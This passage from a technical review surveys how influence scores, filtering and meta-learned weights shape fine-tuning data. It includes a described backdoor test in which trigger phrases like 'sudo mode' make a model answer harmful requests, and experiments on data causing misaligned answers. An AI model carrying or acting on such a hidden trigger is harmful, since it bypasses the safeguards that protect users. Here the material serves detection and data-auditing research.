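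The optimizer causes a larger and better-measured error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They estimated the effect of removing an example from one step, first with the SGD formula and then with a version that follows AdamW's actual updates. The table shows the rank correlation of each estimate with the true effect.

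| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW makes an example's influence harder to trace because the example's gradient stays in the running averages and keeps affecting later updates. The gradient also enters the denominator that sets each parameter's step size, so it changes how far other examples move the model. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) notes that this memory can make batch order matter even over a short stretch of training.

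The AdamW formula roughly doubles the correlation in most of these cases, but a correlation of 0.276 is still poor, and $6\times10^{-6}$ is not a high learning rate for fine-tuning. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. In tests on small image networks, Deng and colleagues found that the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained. This favours methods that estimate effects only a few steps ahead, while exact metagradients follow the optimizer through the whole run.

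Correcting for the optimizer also helps when choosing data. Deng and colleagues got better models from the AdamW formula than from the SGD formula in all four of their selection experiments. *OptiSelect* (2026) likewise reports that LESS's Adam-aware scores consistently beat SGD-based ones for models trained with Adam.

### Noise between training runs

Two runs on identical data give different models if they start from different random parameters or shuffle the data differently. Suppose removing one generated example changes the average validation loss by 0.0001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.00005, half the size of the effect, the developer would need 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it.

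Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed the effect of this noise with a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete. They removed single training examples, retrained the network, and predicted each result by differentiating through the training run. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds.

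Bae and colleagues retrained once for each deleted example, so some of the mismatch between the scores and their retraining results could be noise rather than evidence that the scores measure something other than the effect of retraining without the example. They kept the same starting parameters and initially the same batch order, which should reduce the noise but may not remove it.

Influence scores should predict an example's average effect over many training runs. In the ASTRA experiments, averaging the scores from several trained models helped with this. Noise is also less of a problem for groups of examples. If 100 examples each have an effect of 0.0001 and the effects add up, removing all of them changes the loss by 0.01, which is large enough to see in a single pair of runs.

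Weights that minimize the average validation loss may ignore examples that make training more reliable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also retrained without random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by their effect on the mean and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on the concrete data and 11% on images of digits. Influence functions did not capture these changes in variance well, but differentiating through the training run did.

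### Effects that do not add up

The usual score for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which counts redundant examples in full each time. Heo and colleagues correct this in their interaction-aware method by including the curvature of the validation loss. Let $d_i = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ be the predicted movement of the parameters when the developer adds example $i$ at full weight. The predicted effect of adding a group $S$ is then

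$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx \sum_{i\in S}\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top d_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} d_i^\top H_{\text{val}}\,d_j,$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first sum is the ordinary estimate. The second is the interaction term, which penalizes redundancy in much the same way as the second-order term in Influence Distillation.

Suppose a generator has written the same useful solution twice. For each copy, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top d$ is −0.10 and $d^\top H_{\text{val}}d$ is 0.06. Adding one copy changes the validation loss by −0.10 + 0.06/2 = −0.07. Adding both doubles the first-order term to −0.20 and quadruples the second-order term from 0.03 to 0.12, so the total change is −0.08. The second copy lowers the loss by only 0.01, although its ordinary score is the same as the first copy's.

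Suppose another solution has an ordinary effect of only −0.05, a curvature term of 0.02 and no interaction with the first. It would lower the loss by a further 0.04, so it is a much better second choice than the duplicate. Heo and colleagues select data in this way, adding one example at a time and scoring the remaining candidates against those already chosen.

The first tests of the formula covered six combinations of datasets and small models, using groups of similar examples because these are the hardest to predict. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in every case, by as much as 0.67.

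They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples (5% of a pool of instruction data), selected separately for each of seven tasks. The table gives results for three tasks and the average for all seven.

| Selection method | GSM8K (mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
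| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.7 | 30.9 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The pipelines for ordinary and interaction-aware influence differed only in the new term, so the 9.5-point difference is good evidence that redundancy was a serious problem. However, the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Most of the shortfall of ordinary influence comes from GSM8K, and without AQuA, LESS would score slightly higher on average than random selection. A score of 8.8 on AQuA is also below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

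Nikdan and colleagues found their version of this term to be negligible. Their result probably differs from Heo and colleagues' because they were predicting the effect of one small training step rather than full retraining, in which the parameters move much further.

The interaction term also makes the overall scale of the scores important. If an inaccurate Hessian doubles the length of every predicted movement, the first sum doubles but the interaction term quadruples, so the method penalizes redundancy too strongly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that approximations such as K-FAC often get the scale badly wrong even when the ranking is good. They correct this by comparing the approximate inverse with exact Hessian-vector products and rescaling it, which requires no retraining.

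Changing many weights at once causes another error, which the interaction term does not fix. The formula still adds up the separate movements $d_i$, so it leaves out the change in curvature that made the prediction wrong in the earlier worked example. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi proposed a correction for the parameter movement, but when Heo and colleagues added it to their own formula, it either made little difference or made the predictions much worse.

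### Overfitting the validation set

The validation gradient is an average over a limited number of examples, so it partly reflects their accidental features. Halving its random error takes four times as much trusted data, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

Selection makes this error worse. Suppose none of the generated examples has any real effect, but chance features of the validation set spread their scores around zero in a bell curve. The 5% that look most helpful would still score about two standard deviations better than zero on average. Training on them would lower the loss on this validation set but not on new examples. This may be why most of G-DAUG's lead on the validation sets disappeared on the test sets.

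Computing new scores against the same validation set before every epoch gives the weights more chances to overfit to that set. A separate test set reveals this overfitting but does not prevent it. Developers can reduce it by limiting how much each weight can change, or by assigning one weight to each group of examples, which leaves fewer weights to fit.

### Loss as a measure of behaviour

A larger validation set does not help if its loss measures the wrong thing. The loss on a response covers every token, including names, formatting and incidental details, while the developer may care about a single trait such as honesty. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence traced the answer mainly to training text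 about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

Their method replaces the validation loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations, the numbers that one layer computes for input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in which they vary with the trait. The score becomes

$$c_i = -\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

so a positive value means that more weight on the example would strengthen the trait. For the revenge answer, this pointed to training text about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

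Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, containing, for example, bad medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They scored the examples, removed the worst, retrained the model and used another model to rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept influence worked better than ordinary influence on all four datasets.

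The comparison may overstate the advantage of concept influence for weighting. Ordinary influence was computed from only a few test answers, and averaging over hundreds of validation examples would dilute details like the privacy remark. Concept influence also needs a direction for the trait, and it is unclear what single direction would represent "a good training example".

Results on OASST1, a set of human-written conversations, were less clear. Concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence on very small subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better once the subsets exceeded 10% of the data. The best result came from a simpler filter that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction $v$. With 5% of the data, the filter matched the full dataset's score of 67 for following instructions and lowered the "evil" score from 2.3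 to 0.8. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. However, on synthetic data with faulty mathematics, the filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

### Ranking with imperfect scores

Some of these errors matter little if the developer needs only a ranking. An error that multiplies every score by the same number has no effect on the clipping rule, which rescales the weights to average 1. Errors that vary randomly between examples partly cancel across a group, so a developer can be more confident in lowering the weight of the worst-scoring tenth of the data than in any one example's score.

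Influence scores can also help find wrong labels even when they don't accurately predict the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images, then ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of removing an example on the loss for that same example. When they computed the ranking with the PBRF, the top 20% of images contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions, which closely follow the PBRF, were also much better than checking at random. Errors in generated data would be harder to find this way, because a generator often repeats its mistakes. If the same wrong answer appears 50 times, removing one copy barely changes the loss on it, so its self-influence is low.

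Scores on a validation set can reveal such repeated errors, but they don't reliably identify which feature of an example matters. *Under the Influence* compared GPT-2-type models trained with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction, such as reflexives like "himself". This showed which sentences the model had learned the construction from. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but some did not contain the construction. A developer who reads the top-scoring examples to decide what the generator should write more of could draw the wrong conclusion.

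## What happens when language models are retrained on influence-based weights

The most direct way to check influence scores is to change the training data according to the scores, retrain the model and see whether it behaves as predicted. A fair test also needs a control, in which researchers make the same change to randomly chosen examples. Removing any tenth of a training set alters a model somewhat, so the scores are useful only if using them has a larger effect than choosing examples at random.

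### Finding the responsible examples

An easier test is to check whether the top-scoring examples are of the expected kind. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran three such tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. They computed scores with LiSSA, with a faster approximation called DataInf, and with plain gradient products. They compared these methods with RepSim, which picks the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of the test example.

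One test mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless instruction data. When the data had 230 harmless examples, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered from 0.24% to 90.48%, so the 20 harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. The table shows how often the top-scoring example for a harmful answer was itself harmful.

| Model | Harmful share of data | Gradient products | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
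|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 10.0% | 96.0% |

On Llama, all three influence methods did worse than picking examples at random, which would find a harmful one 8% of the time because 8% of the data is harmful.

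The other tests gave similar results. When the training data taught ten kinds of sentence transformation, LiSSA traced Llama's answers to the right kind only 15.0% of the time, compared with 100% for RepSim. On simple arithmetic problems, however, LiSSA reached 98.0%. In the last test, secret phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model answer harmful requests. Influence methods found an example with the right phrase 72% to 82% of the time when there was one phrase, but only 16% to 43% when there were five.

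Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the top-scoring examples. For recognizing emotions and transforming sentences, models trained on examples chosen by influence did worse than models trained on examples chosen by RepSim. For arithmetic, the examples chosen by every method worked about as well as the full dataset.

They propose three causes for the failures, the first of which is damping. They argue that the Hessian of a model tuned with LoRA is close to zero in most directions, so the damped inverse mostly just divides the gradient by $\lambda$. This would explain why LiSSA and plain gradient products gave nearly identical results. But damping barely affects directions whose curvature is well above $\lambda$, and training gradients tend to lie in such directions. LiSSA may instead have stopped too early, which has the same effect as stronger damping.

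The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence, suggested by large differences in the scores' accuracy between checkpoints. The third is that changes in parameters do not match changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is a weak objection to influence scores because they depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

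Tests like these also assume that the matching examples are the ones the model learned from. *Under the Influence* retrained models without the sentences containing words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. The largest model's accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54%, so it had learned much of the rule from those sentences.

With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences contained the relevant construction when it was the one in "There are few cars", but only 30% did when it was a reflexive like "himself". Many of the sentences without the construction could still help indirectly, as "The boy hurt his knee" might help with "The boy hurt himself".

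Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned both places, and 66% mentioned just one. But when the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5%. A low match rate therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since the model may have learned from indirect evidence. The models were small, with one training run for each setting.

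### Doubling and deleting examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of weighting itself in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters for one epoch on 64,000 instruction examples. The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

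They computed EK-FAC scores against 300 such questions, each paired with an answer that abstains, and took the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful examples, each group making up 2.5% of the data. Two of these examples have scores that look sensible to a human reader. In the helpful one, the answer declines to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland because she is fictional. In the harmful one, the question is whether two musical works are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them confidently.

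Luo and colleagues then gave the selected examples a weight of 2 or 0 and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Doubling the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have made the models abstain more often, and the opposite changes should have made them abstain less. Neither happened reliably. The effects fluctuated during training, were often no larger than those for random examples, and were sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights, and selections of 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent pattern either.

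Deletion also failed for most behaviours in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, which Rosser and Lee published in July 2026 with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda as supervisors. They started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and used LoRA to fine-tune it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the official fine-tuning set. They studied seven behaviours:

- using bold text and other formatting
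- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

They ranked the examples for each behaviour with four kinds of method. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe, a simple classifier for detecting the behaviour in the model's internal activations. The third measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each training example and compared this with the shift on questions that elicit the behaviour. The fourth used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to rate every example.

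Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less. The main exception was refusal, which decreased when examples were removed using the probe or the judge.

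The retrained models only roughly approximated the published OLMo 3 model. The version trained on all 25,000 examples gave a usable reply 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. But influence was not the only method that failed, so better curvature estimates alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

### Rewriting the answers

Luo and colleagues got much larger effects from the same 1,600 examples by replacing each answer with a short reply declining to answer, chosen from 80 templates. They kept the instructions unchanged. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained on questions that have no reliable answer.

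| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replies that agreed to answer had the opposite effect. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened both effects. The models also abstained on some questions they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7% after the most harmful examples were rewritten, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

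Influence scores clearly helped to choose which examples to rewrite. On OLMo 2 1B, choosing examples by influence had larger and more lasting effects than choosing them by gradient products, the loss, a probe or TRAK. The ranking from this small model also worked much better than random choice on the other three models. A developer might therefore be able to score data with a small model and train a large one, which would avoid much of the computation that influence scores require.

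Doubling an example repeats what the model already learns from its training data, while a new answer changes the gradient, which helps explain the gap between doubling and rewriting. When Luo and colleagues computed scores for the rewritten answers, keeping the original model and its curvature fixed, the examples that had scored as harmful now scored as helpful, and their scores shifted the most. The formula therefore predicted the direction of rewriting's effect, although its predictions for doubling and deleting failed.

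The same contrast appeared with OLMo 2 7B when the target was refusal of harmful requests. In the table, "helpful" and "harmful" describe an example's influence score, not its content. The first three tests measure safety on harmful requests, and XSTest checks for needless refusals of harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | WildGuard | XSTest |
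|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2% | 84.1% | 93.7% | 51.6% |
| Rewrite as refusals | Helpful | 88.0% | 85.9% | 95.2% | 25.2% |
| | Harmful | 83.1% | 83.8% | 94.7% | 36.8% |
| | Random | 79.5% | 84.4% | 91.7% | 50.4% |
| Rewrite as agreement | Helpful | 33.4% | 41.6% | 51.4% | 25.2% |
| | Harmful | 47.1% | 58.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| | Random | 34.6% | 63.1% | 67.7% | 44.4% |
| Double the weight | Helpful | 77.9% | 81.6% | 92.4% | 53.6% |
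| | Harmful | 78.4% | 86.3% | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| | Random | 79.3% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 52.4% |
| Delete | Helpful | 78.4% | 82.5% | 94.7% | 47.2% |
| | Harmful | 78.4% | 82.5% | 93.2% | 51.6% |
| | Random | 76.3% | 80.6% | 92.1% | 60.0% |

On HarmBench, doubling the examples scored as helpful made the model less safe and doubling those scored as harmful made it safer, the opposite of what the scores predicted. Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by 8.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random examples. Rewriting examples to agree to every request lowered that score almost as much with random examples as with helpful ones, so the choice of examples mattered less in that case.

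Safety improved, but the XSTest score fell by half. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal and suggest that their set of target requests was too broad. However, the score fell just as far when the new answers agreed to everything, which should have reduced needless refusals. The score must therefore also reflect something else, so it is uncertain how much over-refusal increased.

Changing the text of the training data doesn't always change the model's behavior. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training examples, and the retrained model used bold text as often as before. A commenter on the post tried to replicate this with Claude's help and found that removing bold did reduce the model's use of it, provided the right examples were changed and not only the coding ones. The commenter also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning,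 whereas Rosser and Lee had measured 29%. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning taught much less of the habit than they thought. The commenter warned that this quick replication could contain subtle errors and asked for the original code.

### Changing the mix of easy and hard problems

The clearest gains in mathematics and code came from applying influence scores to whole categories of data. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each example affected the probability of correct answers, then averaged the scores by subject and difficulty. Hard mathematics and programming problems helped most with mathematics, while easy programming problems helped most with code.

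They therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones. They drew the replacements from a larger dataset with solutions from the same generator and kept the total size the same. As a control, they also made the opposite swap. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
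|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| | Recommended swap | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| | Opposite swap | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| | Recommended swap | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| | Opposite swap | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

Accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled for the smaller model, but that was only three more correct answers on a 30-problem test. On AIME 2025, the larger model gained as much from the opposite swap as from the recommended one. The LiveCodeBench results are better evidence because that test has 400 problems. There, the recommended swap beat the opposite one by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger.

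Kou and colleagues call this reweighting, but they replaced examples rather than changing their weights. They also had no control with random replacements. Other researchers had already recommended hard mathematics problems without using influence scores. The finding that easy code helps is more surprising, so it is stronger evidence that the scores were useful.

Another of their tests removed text inside the examples. The scores suggested that a search for another approach after the right answer is useful in training data, though earlier work had treated it as wasteful overthinking. Cutting these passages lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. This fits the prediction, although cutting an equal amount of other text might also have lowered accuracy.

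Averaging by category also cancels some of the random error in individual scores, and the developer then only has to decide which kind of problem to add.

### Narrow targets and earlier training

Success is more likely when the target is narrow. Rosser and Lee showed this in a control experiment with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model.

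| Selection method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the methods worked well here, so a general flaw in them can't explain their failure on broad behaviours. The exception, EK-FAC, removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but left the model giving misaligned answers twice as often. Either it missed the examples that mattered most or the results vary a lot between runs.

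The video detector described earlier, which gained 1.2 points from influence-based weights, also had a narrow target. But a narrow target isn't enough to make weighting by influence work, because doubling or deleting examples failed for abstention, which is fairly narrow too.

The model's training before fine-tuning also matters. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on programming problems alone, it still began to lean liberal and present both sides of an issue, so removing a small group of political examples would not have prevented this. Refusal did not increase with programming data alone, but appeared when they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal. This suggests the model learned to refuse from specific examples.

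The proposed explanation is that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these behaviours as parts of an assistant persona. Before fine-tuning, the model goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and reasoning. Fine-tuning on almost any chat data may then bring out the whole persona. As evidence, starting the mid-trained model's reply with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model in most respects, though not in refusing requests.

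One commenter added that OLMo's mid-training data already resembles its fine-tuning data, and that the boundary between the two stages is blurring. The authors agreed, and said they had therefore repeated some experiments with the model from before mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the behaviour of telling users that their feelings are valid. But that behaviour doesn't fit the explanation very well, because other tests suggested that the original model had learned it during fine-tuning, and filtering had failed there too.

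Another commenter described earlier experiments in which a model picked up a preference even after researchers had removed every example that seemed to convey it. The commenter suspected that the relevant features are spread through the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the authors replied that an expert could probably still spot a slight slant in each example. If either is right, nearly every example contributes a little, so scoring whole examples does little to separate them.

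A third commenter called the title mildly misleading, and an author agreed that the results do not apply to pretraining. Filtering pretraining data can strongly affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that when developers filter a subject out of the pretraining data, the loss on that subject falls more slowly as they add compute. The filter therefore has a larger effect on bigger training runs, at least when the model has not learned the subject in earlier training.

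### Redundancy, compute and false data

A small change to the training data has a limited effect when many other examples teach the same thing. In the financial advice experiment, removing examples at random took out half of the bad ones but lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only a quarter. Removing 97% of the bad examples lowered it to zero. If 10,000 examples in a set of 64,000 teach a behaviour, deleting 1,600 of them leaves 8,400, and doubling the weight of 1,600 raises the total weight of the 10,000 by 16%. Rewriting 1,600 answers is a bigger change because the new answers teach something that may be rare in the rest of the data.

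With enough compute, removing poor data can make a model worse. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found an early sign of this in models that match images with text. At the smallest compute budget, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data gave the best results and keeping 40% gave the worst. With 20 times as much compute, the order reversed, because the good examples in a small set become less useful when the model sees them repeatedly.

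In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained language models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on unfiltered random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. On a sample of 670 million tokens, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it.

Small models did better with filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with unfiltered text than with any of the five filters. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook a standard filter called RefinedWeb after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three epochs on 2 billion and ten epochs on 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text only after about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times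 the compute they cite for a leading model, so they expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

They also added documents with their words in random order to the data. These documents hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with them than without, in all but the most extreme mixture. Shuffled text still contains information about which words occur together, and a large enough model can learn to treat it separately from normal text.

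False data is different, because a model cannot recognize it as a separate kind of text. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. Mohri and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the probability of an answer is its share of the similar training examples. Let $P$ be the share that give the correct answer, and suppose that a filter keeps a fraction $k_{\text{right}}$ of the correct examples and $k_{\text{wrong}}$ of the incorrect ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the correct answer by

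$$-\log\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{k_{\text{wrong}}}{k_{\text{right}}}\right).$$

Suppose the filter keeps 80% of the correct examples and 20% of the incorrect ones. If 90% of the examples were correct before filtering, the loss falls by only 0.08. If 40% were correct, it falls by 0.60, and the probability of the correct answer rises from 40% to 73%. A filter that keeps correct and incorrect examples at the same rate leaves the loss unchanged, and one that discards a larger share of the correct examples than of the incorrect ones raises it.

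Web text seems to be close to the first case. When Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages against exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. Generated data can be much closer to the second case, because generators often repeat their mistakes. More compute would not fix these repeated mistakes, so they are a good reason to lower the weights of examples that contain them. But influence scores can reveal them only if the validation set includes questions whose answers they affect.

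## Learning weights from a few training steps at a time

An influence score describes a model that has already been trained, so a developer who uses it has to train, score the data and train again. Another approach to the bilevel problem is to adjust the data weights during training, based on how they affect the next step or few steps.

### One cycle

Suppose the model has parameters $\theta$ and the examples in the current batch have weights $w_i$. One cycle of the method works as follows:

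1. **Trial step.** The developer temporarily updates the model with the current weights: $\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$.
2. **Validation.** They compute the gradient of the validation loss at $\theta'$.
3. **Weight update.** Because $\theta'$ depends on the weights, the chain rule gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to each one, and the developer moves the weight in the opposite direction:

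$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

4. **Real step.** They discard $\theta'$, return to $\theta$ and update the model with the new weights.

For plain gradient descent, the slope is essentially the gradient product that TracIn uses, so it estimates an example's influence after the next step rather than at the end of training.

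This example uses the earlier points 1, 2 and 6, with a validation target of 2 and a starting fit of 0. With weights of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the trial step moves the fit to 0.9, where the validation gradient is −1.1. The slopes for the three points are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.66. All three points look helpful, especially the 6, because it pulls the fit toward the target fastest. Subtracting the slopes from the original weights gives new weights of 1.11, 1.22 and 1.66, and the real step then moves the fit to 1.35.

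### A weight for every example

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) points out that older weighting rules favour different examples. AdaBoost and focal loss emphasize examples that are hard for the model, while self-paced learning starts with easy ones, which is safer when some labels are wrong. The paper instead uses the validation loss to set the weights. For each batch, its method starts with all weights at zero, computes the slopes and turns them into weights with the clipping rule from earlier.

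*Learning Data Manipulation for Augmentation and Weighting* (2019) adapted a reward-learning algorithm to learn data weights. The same algorithm could train a network that alters existing examples to make new ones. Making new examples worked better when there was little data, and weighting worked better when some classes were much rarer than others.

SunGen, the method from *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, applied the cycle to fully generated datasets. It learns a weight for each generated example, trains the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, and judges the weights by reverse cross-entropy on other generated examples. Suppose that there are two classes, a random fraction $q$ of the validation labels are wrong, and the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$. Up to a constant factor, the average reverse cross-entropy is

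$$(1-q)(1-p) + q\,p = q + (1-2q)(1-p).$$

With 30% wrong labels, this is $0.3 + 0.4(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, as it is with perfect labels. Ordinary cross-entropy on the same labels is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so it penalizes a model for being confident and right. But the argument only holds if the errors are random. If the generator mislabels most reviews of a certain kind, $q$ is above 0.5 for those reviews and the loss is lowest for the wrong answer.

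SunGen then used the weights to select a subset of the generated data for training the final classifier. This classifier's accuracy kept improving during training, whereas a classifier trained on all the generated data began to overfit to errors in the data.

Learning a separate weight for every example becomes difficult as the dataset grows. A weight changes only when its example appears in a batch, so fine-tuning for one to three epochs gives it one to three noisy updates. A newly generated example has no learned weight, even if the dataset already contains hundreds of similar examples.

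Large models also make computation and memory a problem. Du, Li and Yang (2026) report in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* that each weight update takes three backward passes through the model, even with a single trial step and an approximate derivative. Methods that solve for the inverse-Hessian product during training also need a lot of memory. According to Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *BROS*, these methods keep an extra variable as large as the model, and second-order differentiation stores several sets of intermediate results. Their method lowers peak memory by up to 44.9% by working in random low-dimensional subspaces, but their language models had only 280 million parameters.

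*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) distinguishes these two approaches from a newer group of methods that use only ordinary gradients. ScaleBiO belongs to that group.

### One weight for each source

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, learn one weight for each data source, which reduces millions of weights to ten or twenty. They also avoid second derivatives by training two copies of the model. The plain copy, $\theta_T$, trains only on the weighted training data. The guided copy, $\theta_V$, also trains on the validation set. With $p$ for the source weights, which add up to one, the problem becomes

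$$\min_{p,\,\theta_V}\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta_V) + \alpha\Big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta_V;p) - \min_{\theta_T}L_{\text{train}}(\theta_T;p)\Big].$$

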